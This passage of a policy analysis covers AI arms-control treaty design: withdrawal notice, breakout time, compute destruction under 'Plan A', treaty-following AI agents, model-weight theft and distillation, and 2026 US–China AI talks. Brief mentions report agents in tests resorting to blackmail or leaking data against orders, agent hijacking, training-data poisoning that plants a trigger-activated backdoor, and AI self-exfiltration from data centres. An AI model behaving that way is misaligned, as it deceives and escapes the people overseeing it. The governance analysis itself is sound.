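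Those are reasonable aims, since New START did not cover Russia's shorter-range weapons or include China. But a broader treaty would probably take years to negotiate, and the old limits had already expired. A government that wants better terms can end the limits in a fixed-term treaty by letting it expire, whereas under a treaty with no end date it has to persuade its partner or leave openly.

A rough calculation shows when fixed terms are worth this risk. Suppose an unlimited agreement has a 6% annual risk of collapse because one side feels trapped in bad terms, and renegotiating every five years would cut that risk to 2%. The unlimited agreement has a 40% chance of lasting 15 years. The renewable one has a 74% chance of avoiding collapse between renewals, but it must also be renewed twice. If each renewal has an 85% chance of success, the agreement's overall chance of lasting 15 years is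 53%. If each has a 70% chance, the overall chance falls to 36%. In this example, fixed terms are the better choice if each renewal has more than about a 73% chance of success.

Drafters can get some of the benefits of both permanent and fixed-term agreements by making an agreement permanent but requiring regular reviews. The ABM Treaty had unlimited duration, but its parties had to review it together every five years. An AI agreement would need much more frequent reviews, because better algorithms would make a fixed cap less effective long before five years were up. The permanent text could set out the basic duties and leave the numerical limits to an annex that the parties review every few months.

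### Grounds and notice for withdrawal

Most arms treaties let a party leave if extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party itself decides whether this has happened, so the condition is less demanding than it sounds.

President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the ABM Treaty. He argued that the treaty kept the country from defending itself against missiles from terrorists or rogue states, and that the world had changed since the Soviet Union collapsed. Russia called the decision a mistake but could not contest it. The withdrawal took effect six months later, in June 2002. Before then, Bush and Putin signed another treaty, which reduced their countries' deployed warheads. The day after the withdrawal, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, an earlier agreement that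 had never entered into force.

Such an easy exit may tempt governments to use it. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement could build frontier AI, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over exits from other treaties. But the naval treaty bound its members until the end of 1936 and then let any of them end it with two years' notice, so it is better evidence for a minimum period before exit than for having no exit.

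Leaving out a clause on exit or suspension does not keep a determined government in an agreement. New START had no provision for suspension, and Russia suspended it anyway. A government with no lawful way out may stop complying, and its partners then get no notice.

The AI proposals differ widely on how much notice members must give before withdrawing. The version of the MIRI draft published by If Anyone Builds It requires twelve months. Finke recommends four, which is shorter than most of the notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Allison Nau studied in 2010. He is concerned that a country outside the agreement could acquire enough chips to match the members and start building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier facility so far took about four months, so members bound by a longer notice period might be overtaken while they waited to leave.

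A short notice period helps the parties respond to an outsider, but gives each less protection against the other leaving. Drafters could let both parties relax their own limits within weeks if inspectors confirmed that an outsider was close to the limit. A party that wanted to leave for any other reason would still have to give a year's notice.

### Notice against breakout time

Even a year's notice may protect the other side very little. Suppose an agreement requires 12 months' notice and forbids a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP until the notice runs out, but allows data centre construction at any time. A party that needs 12 months to build and equip a large data centre could do so during the notice period, then complete the run in about a month on 100,000 H100s.

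| Construction finished before notice | Time from notice to the forbidden model, if the party waits | Time if it does not wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 months | 13 months |
| Half | 13 months | 7 months |
| All | 13 months | 1 month |

The notice period does not slow a party that has built nothing, because construction takes a year anyway. It delays a fully prepared party only if that party observes the notice period after deciding to leave. If the other side has prepared nothing and also needs 13 months, it could end up a year behind.

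The US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty was safer because missile defences were slow to build. The United States put its first new interceptor into a silo in Alaska in July 2004, more than two years after the treaty ended, so Russia had plenty of time to respond.

North Korea shows the opposite danger. In 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it revived that notice and declared that it would leave the next day, instead of after the usual three months. It had run its reactor and accumulated fuel containing plutonium while it was a member, and it tested a bomb in 2006. Many governments still do not recognise its withdrawal, but this did not slow the programme.

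An agreement therefore has to keep breakout time long while everyone is still complying. It could ban data centres large enough for a forbidden training run, or put the equipment that links chips into large clusters under inspectors' control, so that a party that left would need months to assemble a large enough cluster. Any notice period would add to that delay.

### Conditions for relaxing the limits

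A government that expects large economic gains from AI will want to know under what conditions the limits could rise. Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, from most to least important: whether they track the real danger, how much sovereignty they leave to each government, whether everyone can tell when a condition has been met, and whether similar conditions have worked before.

The conditions that are easiest to check tend to be poor measures of danger. For example, governments could raise the cap after a period without serious AI incidents. One database counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. But a good record with permitted models is weak evidence that stronger ones are safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an incident.

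A safety test has a similar problem, because developers would work hard to pass it whether or not their models had become safer. Finke describes a test in which paid experts spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers, but none found a method that worked on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found such a method within five days, so a cap that depended on the first result would have risen too soon.

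A council of experts could consider all the evidence and judge whether continued development was safe enough. But its members might weigh the dangers differently from the governments. A president worried about unemployment could object to a decision based only on the risk of extinction. A government that feared being overruled might not sign the agreement.

Finke's solution is to impose the limits at once and work out the conditions later. During a five-year term, a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. The governments would then have to accept them. If the governments could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The idea comes from the ozone negotiations, in which governments first agreed to cooperate on research and adopted binding limits later. Finke reverses the order because AI advances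 much faster than the ozone layer was thinning.

Postponing the hardest question makes the agreement easier to sign, but a government that had tired of the limits could reject every proposal and wait for the agreement to expire. If the limits instead continued until both governments agreed to change them, the more cautious government could keep them forever. As a compromise, the cap could rise slightly each year, on a schedule set at the beginning, unless both governments agreed on something else. Neither would then get its preferred outcome by refusing to negotiate.

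### What a leaving state must give up

The MIRI draft deals with breakout directly. During the twelve-month notice period, a withdrawing state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous systems after it leaves. It must hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it would still be subject to the draft's protective actions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, does not require a withdrawing state to return the nuclear technology it acquired as a member.

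This clause would protect the remaining members well if the leaving state obeyed it. But a government usually leaves because it wants to do something the agreement forbids, and the clause offers it no lawful way to do so. It would lose its chips if it gave notice, but if it openly broke the agreement, it would keep them, at least for a time. A small country that depended on the coalition might obey anyway, but the United States or China probably would not.

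A gentler clause might be more effective. It could let a departing state keep the chips it had when it signed but require it to surrender any it gained under the agreement. The state would then have something to lose by skipping the exit procedure, and the other members would face a rival with no more chips than it started with.

### Plan A's breakdown terms

Plan A follows a similar principle on a far larger scale. The two countries build enormous amounts of compute while the deal holds, and the new compute disappears if it fails. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, describes how this would work:

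1. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds its own in Canada, next to the United States.
2. If the deal breaks down, neither country can defend its distant data centres. Each destroys its own chips as it leaves, so that the other cannot capture them.
3. Both fall back on "cold storage", smaller stocks of chips that they set aside earlier in roughly the proportions they held before the deal.

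The rival would also control kill switches, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Each country's chips would need regular encrypted messages from the other to keep running. The co-author thinks data centres further from the rival would be more dangerous, because the two countries might fight over them or decide that destroying them was not worth the trouble.

The plan needs such drastic terms because compute would keep growing while improvements in software stayed on hold, so a later intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, would be much faster. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an explosion about five times faster. One that would have taken a year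 before the deal would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

Destruction of the new chips would have to be nearly complete. If the deal collapsed in 2033 and 5% of them survived, the world would have about six times as much compute as before the deal, and an intelligence explosion would run about three and a half times as fast. Destruction would also have to be quick, because if discovering and confirming a violation took several days, the violator might already have copied its improved models to another site.

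Forethought's main doubt about Plan A is whether governments would destroy each other's data centres after a violation. As in nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation would discourage them. If the United States broke the agreement, China could not destroy American data centres without losing its own. The losses would also include chip factories and robots, because these could otherwise rebuild the lost compute. By then, they might make up most of the physical economy.

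China would have another reason to hesitate before punishing an American violation, because doing so would leave it much weaker relative to the United States. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20%, a ratio of less than two to one. For compute in cold storage, the ratio is ten to one. A future American president could therefore be tempted to end the deal to regain the old lead.

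Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could carry out the destruction without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but it would also make mistakes far more damaging. At the false-alarm rate in the earlier inspection example, automatic destruction would have a 50% chance of wrecking both economies by mistake within about seven years.

Its other, more promising proposal is for governments to stop building data centres and advance cautiously through better software instead. That would leave less compute to destroy, which matters because getting rid of valuable chips would be very hard, and governments could still add chips later. But secret projects could steal improved software more easily than hardware, and larger models with human-readable reasoning may be safer than small, efficient ones without it.

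Even a perfectly executed breakdown would not restore the conditions that existed before the deal. Under Plan A, companies publish their algorithms, and China catches up in software and probably in chip technology. Its engineers would keep what they had learned even if a kill switch were used.

### Whether both capitals could accept the same terms

This lasting transfer of knowledge is central to Friedman's criticism. Plan A would attract Beijing by giving it access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and a place near the frontier. Friedman argues that Washington would reject these same concessions. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment enforced by technology. He also thinks the exposed data centres could provoke an attack in a crisis, since each government might feel it had to use or seize them before losing them. Mongolia and Canada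 would also have their own demands.

A critic raised a related objection, doubting that China would feel it needed a deal. An author from the AI Futures Project conceded that the argument for Chinese interest would weaken if China caught up, but replied that the United States would then have more reason to sign, because whichever country is falling behind wants a deal more. This does not fully answer Friedman, because a deal needs both countries and the reply explains only why one of them would be interested at any given time.

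Kokotajlo offers a better answer in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox. He argues that a leading country has its own reasons to slow down, because its AI systems might turn against it or let a president seize permanent power. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects this would slow Chinese developers too, since they build heavily on American progress. The United States could then act first without any concession from China, though it would have to accept the risk that China never matched its regulation.

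The same critic, in *Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that Plan A has no procedure for settling disagreements short of destruction. In the scenario, a Chinese company discovers in 2031 how to make AI learn on the job. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents argue by telephone until Xi gives way. The Plan A author replied that the team had deliberately left the rules loose and would welcome a better structure.

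A modest improvement would be to suspend the disputed method for 90 days while a joint technical panel reports on it. Friedman prefers a still more gradual approach that begins with narrow duties, limited inspections, concessions that either side can reverse, and outside help in settling disputes. Far less would be lost if such an agreement failed, but it would also constrain much less while it lasted.

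### AI systems that follow treaties

All of these clauses depend on governments that can change their minds. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes building part of the commitment into the AI systems that governments use. A treaty-following agent would follow its government's instructions unless doing so would violate a designated treaty. For example, it would refuse an official's order to falsify a chip registry.

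As governments gave more work to such agents, more of their conduct would comply automatically, perhaps with fewer intrusive inspections. This could be especially useful for promises that a stronger country would later want to break. For example, a leading country might promise to share the benefits of AI, but a weaker one could not enforce the promise once the gap between them had grown. The promise would be easier to believe if the leader's own agents managed the transfers and would not stop them.

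Developers cannot yet make AI systems reliably obey a given set of rules. In tests, some agents have resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information despite direct orders not to. Attackers might also hijack an agent or change its settings. A government could show inspectors its obedient agents while using others for forbidden work, so someone would still have to check which systems it was running.

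Agents would also need a way to interpret vague treaty language, using either the general rules of international law or special rules and a tribunal's rulings. Governments would have to settle who is responsible when an agent breaks the treaty. The article argues that the agent's actions should legally count as those of the state that deployed it, and that the agent need not be a legal person. It leaves aside agents that private companies deploy, which is a serious gap for a cap on training, because companies do most frontier training.

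Withdrawal poses another problem for treaty-following agents. Few governments would accept agents that kept following the treaty after a lawful withdrawal, because the government would have given up its right to leave. If the agents instead stopped following the treaty at that point, a new president could release all of them by giving notice. Such agents might therefore prevent many violations while an agreement lasted, but they would do little to stop a government from ending it.

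## Comparing collapse with the secret theft of models

A government that doubts an agreement will last can instead try to stay safe by keeping its developers ahead of their rivals and guarding their models closely enough that nobody can copy them. Scher and Thiergart accept that the United States might not need an agreement if export controls on chips and very strong security for model weights preserved its lead. Washington could then control frontier development through domestic law, at least in the short term.

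An international AI agreement can collapse, and a country guarding its lead in AI can lose that lead if a rival steals its leading model. A government has to compare these risks to choose between the two strategies, or to decide how much money and political effort to put into each.

### How the two failures differ

| | Collapse of an agreement | Theft of model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | A government, usually its leader | A team of hackers or a single employee |
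| How many people must go along | Officials, company executives and often legislators | A few people who can keep a secret |
| Who notices | Everyone, often before it takes effect | Possibly nobody |
| How fast harm follows | Weeks to years, depending on breakout time | Days, if the thief has enough chips |
| Whether anyone can undo it | Sometimes, through a new agreement | No |

A collapse is easier to respond to than a secret theft because it is public. The other government knows that the limits no longer hold, so it can resume development, ask for talks, or both. The parties can also repair some of the damage, as the United States did when it rejoined the Paris Agreement.

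Nobody can undo the theft of a model. In February 2023 Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of its language model LLaMA, and about a week later somebody posted them online. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but copies were already spreading.

That leak was at least public. After a secret theft, the victim may keep planning around a lead it no longer has. A government that believes it is eight months ahead might tell its developers to spend six of those months on safety tests. If a rival already has the model, those tests give the rival six months to pull ahead.

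### What a thief can take

*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, lists model weights, algorithms, practical know-how and chips among the things China may want to steal. Chinese companies can also learn from American models without stealing any of these, by a method called distillation. Each kind of loss does a different amount of harm and needs a different defence.

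Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without repeating the enormous training run that produced it. The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, a stolen model of that size would fit on a few portable drives, and about 40 H100s could run a copy.

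In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which requires no break-in. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

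Distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and a developer using it still needs a capable model of its own to improve. According to Just Security, exactly how much capability distillation transfers is uncertain. Distillation is also common in legitimate research. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that the industry largely accepts academics distilling commercial models, provided they are not building a competing product. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict distillation by competitors, but Lohn thinks it is unclear whether American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage forbid it.

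Stolen research ideas can stay useful for longer than a stolen model, which falls behind as better ones appear. A stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. He did most of the copying over about a year, and Google did not notice until months after that. A jury later convicted him.

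Documents often leave out what a rival most needs. Lohn's example is the machines that print the most advanced chips, which are hard to build from stolen designs and even harder to keep running without decades of experience. But companies are now writing such experience down for AI agents to use, and hackers could copy those records too.

### How well developers protect their weights

RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* called the weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work because they contain the results of its spending on data, algorithms and compute. The study identified 38 distinct ways to attack a developer, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The study also estimated which attacks would be feasible for different attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states, and defined five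 security levels.

A developer at level 1 can stop amateurs. A developer at level 3 should stop organised cybercriminals and disloyal employees, and one at level 5 could plausibly stop the most capable states even when the theft is one of their top priorities.

Developers seem to be nearer the middle of this scale than the top. Thiergart estimated in a talk, *Security*, that most frontier developers had only just finished level 2 and were working towards level 3, while the most advanced might be starting on parts of level 4. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 3 or just below it. The newspaper relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the claim, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*,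 writes that the same assessments placed both companies below level 3.

Both estimates are informal, but they agree. If they are right, the companies may be able to keep out a criminal gang but probably not a determined foreign intelligence service.

Reaching level 5 will take time because its requirements are still at an early stage. A first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared only in 2026. *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that security teams at the companies want stronger protection but are trying not to slow development. This conflict matters to a government that relies on protecting its lead from theft. If strict security slowed American developers by 20% while Chinese developers kept their pace, an eight-month lead would disappear in 40 months without any theft.

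The lack of a publicly confirmed state theft of frontier weights is only slightly reassuring. Suppose the true risk is 20% a year and victims discover a quarter of thefts. Three years without a discovery would still be 86% likely. If victims discovered every theft, three such years would be only 51% likely, so they would be stronger evidence that the risk was lower. Outsiders can see whether an agreement has lasted ten years, but a developer that has noticed no theft in that time may have missed one.

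### Whether China would try

Lohn describes China's motives as mixed. In his view, American companies are racing to build the most capable AI at almost any cost, while Chinese companies are trying to reach as many users as possible with cheap, good-enough models. Beijing blocks American AI services, and as of April 2026 it had not bought the chips that Washington had recently agreed to sell. It may also fear hidden flaws in foreign models. Researchers have shown that 250 documents planted in a model's training data can be enough to make it misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger, so a stolen model might have been sabotaged.

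But the reasons to steal models are getting stronger. The best models now give their users an advantage in cyberattacks. When Lohn testified, Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from the public, and he pointed out that China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. AI companies also hold lists of thousands of unpatched software vulnerabilities, which would be valuable to hackers even without the model.

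American chip controls probably make model weights more tempting to steal. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that limits on remote computing will mainly affect pretraining, the large runs that give a model its basic abilities. A thief who steals weights gets the result of such a run. However, the controls also limit how many copies the thief can use.

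### A worked comparison

All the probabilities in this comparison are illustrative. Suppose an agreement has a 10% annual risk of collapse. Suppose also that a rival has a 25% chance each year of seriously trying to steal a frontier model and an 80% chance of succeeding if it tries, which makes the annual risk of theft 20%. By the survival formula, the chance of a collapse within five years is 41%, and that of at least one theft is 67%.

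Theft is more likely than collapse (67% compared with 41%), but it may do less harm. Its expected loss is smaller if it does less than about 61% of the harm of a collapse, because 41 divided by 67 is about 0.61.

| What changes | Collapse within 5 years | Theft within 5 years | Theft is the smaller expected loss if it does less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% | 67% | 61% of the harm of a collapse |
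| Better security cuts the thief's chance of success from 80% to 20% | 41% | 23% | 181% |
| The chance of a serious attempt doubles to 50% a year | 41% | 92% | 44% |
| A better agreement halves the annual risk of collapse to 5% | 23% | 67% | 34% |

Better security makes the largest difference to this comparison. With it, the expected loss from theft would be smaller than that from a collapse, even if theft did 1.8 times as much harm.

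The calculation treats five years with three thefts the same as five years with one. At a 20% annual risk, one theft would occur every five years on average. If every theft did further harm, because each gave the thief a newer model, the threshold in the first row would fall from 61% to 41%.

### What determines the harm of a theft

The thief's compute matters most for economic and scientific uses, which need many copies of a model. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute and China about 15%, so China has a fifth as much. Suppose the harm from a theft is proportional to the thief's compute, and a theft by a rival with as much compute as the United States would be as harmful as a collapse. A Chinese theft would then do 20% as much harm as a collapse, well below the 61% threshold.

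Harm may not fall that quickly, because the first copies probably go to the most valuable tasks. If harm instead falls with the square root of compute, a Chinese theft would do 45% of the harm. That share would pass the threshold by the time China had half as much compute as the United States, when it would reach 71%.

Limits on compute offer much less protection against cyberattacks. In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for overseas data centres that rent advanced computing to Chinese companies above a threshold of roughly 750 H100s. That many chips could run about 19 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3, each working on several tasks at once, so a thief could do serious damage without reaching the threshold.

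Theft would also do less harm if the stolen model soon became outdated. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* puts China eight months behind the United States, so a theft that closed this gap would save China about eight months. If one such theft happens every five years on average, the expected loss over five years is eight months of lead. An agreement with a 10% annual risk of collapse completes about 3.7 of its first five years on average, so the expected loss is about 16 months of protection. If a month of lead and a month of protection are worth the same, collapse does about twice as much harm.

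Faster progress normally makes a stolen model obsolete sooner, but a model that can do most AI research itself is an exception. The thief could use it to design its successors and so keep up. A theft at that point might shorten the victim's lead by far more than eight months.

The terms of an agreement can increase or reduce the harm from theft. Under a halt, nobody trains a better model, so a stolen one would stay at the frontier for years. The theft might do little damage while the halt lasted, but it would make cheating much faster. A follower with the leader's weights would skip the 12 months that a secret project needed to catch up in Gan's example, so inspectors would have 12 fewer months to detect the cheating.

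Plan A would reduce the harm of a collapse by having each country destroy its new data centres, which Buteau calls "mutually assured compute destruction" in *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast*. If this halved the harm, theft would be the smaller expected loss only if it did less than about 30% of the harm a collapse would do without this measure. Theft would also make up a larger share of the remaining danger.

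### How each risk affects the other

Countries that share their research have less reason to steal it from each other. Plan A's shared research would end most theft of ideas, though the weights would stay secret, even from the researchers. Sharing would also make the weights less valuable to steal, because a rival could train a similar model itself if it had the chips and the rules allowed it. But Planned Obsolescence acknowledges that companies would lose most of their intellectual property and the United States would give up a large part of its lead.

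To keep inspections from helping thieves, Scher and Thiergart suggest testing models inside trusted execution environments, sealed parts of a chip that run only code both sides have approved. They warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-funded state.

A government might still accept a higher risk of theft in return for a more durable agreement. Suppose a theft does 30% as much harm as a collapse. With annual risks of 10% for collapse and 20% for theft, the combined expected loss over five years is about 61% of the harm from a collapse. If inspections cut the annual risk of collapse to 6% but raised that of theft to 25%, the expected loss would fall to about 50%.

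Some monitoring would also make theft harder. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting how fast data can leave groups of chips, which would slow down anyone copying weights out. Copying 2.8 terabytes would take more than three days at 10 megabytes per second and almost 11 months at 100 kilobytes per second, although a limit that low would also restrict what the operator could sell.

A discovered theft could end an agreement. If there is a 20% chance of theft each year, victims discover a quarter of thefts, and half of those discoveries end the agreement, the annual risk of collapse rises from 10% to about 12%, and the risk of collapse within five years rises from 41% to 48%. If victims discovered every theft and reacted the same way, the five-year risk would rise to 65%. Better detection of theft could therefore make an agreement more fragile unless its text provides a milder response, such as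 compensation or a temporary suspension of the thief's access to shared research.

In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi made an agreement about theft itself, promising that their governments would not hack companies to steal commercial secrets for their own industries. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a time, although the decline had begun before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. Lohn recalls the optimism of that period and says he hears less of it now.

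### The distillation dispute of 2026

The dispute over distillation is an early test of whether accusations of theft can stop governments from cooperating on AI. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had made more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fake accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account. A busy customer could easily make that many, so such accounts are hard to tell from real ones.

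In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused mostly Chinese groups of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that this could complicate President Trump's upcoming visit to Beijing. American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no specific promises.

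The dispute became more public on 22 July, when Kratsios said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, which the company had released days earlier. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, and the Chinese embassy called the accusation "entirely unfounded". Moonshot attributed the model's improvement to design changes. According to CTV News, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told Reuters that Chinese retaliation could "scuttle" the AI dialogue and the Trump-Xi meeting, both planned for September.

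On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency issued a joint warning that named six Chinese companies. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. CyberScoop quotes the agencies' claim that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. China rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

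The presidents still met later that month and agreed to hold an AI dialogue. That is mildly encouraging, but a dialogue requires little of either side. The accusations might have done more damage to an agreement that required inspectors to enter American data centres, because its opponents could have argued that Washington was giving the thieves access.

Later evidence suggests that distillation helps Chinese developers, but not that it explains most of their progress. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that stronger American defences had slowed both Moonshot and Z.AI, and were part of the reason Z.AI missed its November target for a new flagship model. Moonshot responded by distilling models from Google and Meta instead. It still needed chips, however, and expected the time between its major releases to grow from the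 usual six months to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing. These accounts come from unnamed people, some of whom may have reasons to exaggerate or play down the effect.

Better defences will not stop distillation completely. Martindale points out that developers can buy records of other people's conversations with American models, so the American company has no suspicious account to block.

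In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend keeping export controls and access to American models out of the AI talks. This seems sensible for a modest exchange about shared technical risks, but it would not work for a cap on training compute. A developer could train a model below the cap on answers from a model far above it, a practice called distillation, and inspectors would count only the smaller model's compute. Negotiators would have to specify which kinds of distillation the agreement allows.

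A shared definition may be possible. The Straits Times reports that Chinese developers have asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection of those models' answers. Both governments could start with the clearest cases, such as the use of thousands of fake accounts.

### The case for putting theft first

The US government might never reach an agreement with Beijing, but it can require American developers to improve their security now, without China's consent. Lohn suggests that Congress demand proof of good security before giving the companies public money or easing regulations for them. Because improving security will take years, the government will start too late if it waits for negotiations to fail.

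Work to secure model weights would also be useful if the negotiations succeeded. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors can monitor every running copy of a model only if its weights cannot leave the data centre. The same protection would make it harder for an AI system to copy itself out of the data centre.

The largest losses may involve models the public has never seen. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that America's advantage depends on protecting its companies' internal models. A Chinese company can distil a public model without stealing it, and most leading Chinese models are free to download. A stolen internal model could give China abilities it has no other way to get, and Washington might not find out until China used them.

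### The case for putting collapse first

Even perfect security would not preserve a lead for long, because a rival can catch up through its own research. If China is eight months behind, a leader that wanted to stay ahead could spend at most eight months on extra safety work. A rather fragile agreement, with a 10% annual risk of collapse, would provide an average of about 44 months of joint restraint in its first five years, more than five times as long.

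A guarded lead also lets the race continue. Suppose the loss is zero if an agreement holds and nobody steals anything, and 100 if the agreement collapses, and that a theft adds 30 under a guarded lead but 10 under an agreement that shares research. With the original probabilities, the agreement has an expected loss of 41 from collapse and 7 from theft, or 48 in total. The guarded lead has an expected loss of 20 from theft, plus any harm the race would cause without theft. The guarded lead is better only if that harm is below 28.

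People who trust the leader to use its advantage carefully may think the harm is that low, but Kokotajlo would not. He says in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that loss of control is more likely than not under current race conditions.

The figure of 28 is also hard to reach because a collapse mostly returns the two countries to a race. For the guarded lead to be better, racing after a collapse would have to be more than three and a half times as harmful as racing without ever having an agreement. That could happen if the agreement let both countries build huge amounts of compute and then failed before they could destroy it. It is much less likely under an agreement that also limits the number of chips.

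## Assessing the US–China understandings of 2026

By December 2026 the United States and China had reached four understandings about AI. None limits what either country may train. But a demanding agreement would need both governments, so their modest commitments are the best real case to apply the tests to.

### What the two governments agreed

The official talks began in Geneva in May 2024, when officials from the White House and the State and Commerce Departments met a Chinese delegation drawn from six state and party bodies, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that the two governments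 never scheduled a second round after President Trump took office in 2025.

At their May 2026 summit in Beijing, Trump and Xi revived the idea of a dialogue on AI. Four days later, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold one. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that Washington issued no matching statement. However, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

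In September, US and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). A few days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the presidents agreed to set up a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans must be involved in major military decisions, and Trump told reporters that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

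| Date | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| May 2026 | No written statement on a dialogue | The governments will hold a dialogue on AI |
| September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", meeting next by November, and a channel for "SI incidents" | An AI dialogue, meeting next in November, and a channel for AI-related incidents |
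| November 2026 | Bessent: no major military operation without a human involved | Xi: the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control |

The September versions differ mainly in vocabulary. The White House announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the phrase used by the US side", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*. The difference could matter once the channel has written rules, because a government that wanted to hide an ordinary AI failure could claim that the channel covered only superintelligence.

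The American and Chinese versions from November differ in substance. Bessent described a rule about military operations. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese wording from the state news agency Xinhua, and it is a general aim that Xi put to Trump. The Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the military understanding. In a dispute, Washington would have little evidence beyond Bessent's account of a conversation.

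Bessent's account is also imprecise. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that in the interview he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then spoke only of "major" actions and operations. Under the narrower version, a drone could choose its own target in a border skirmish.

It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November round. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But the summit reports from NPR, Reuters and VOA describe only what the presidents agreed and mention no separate session of officials.

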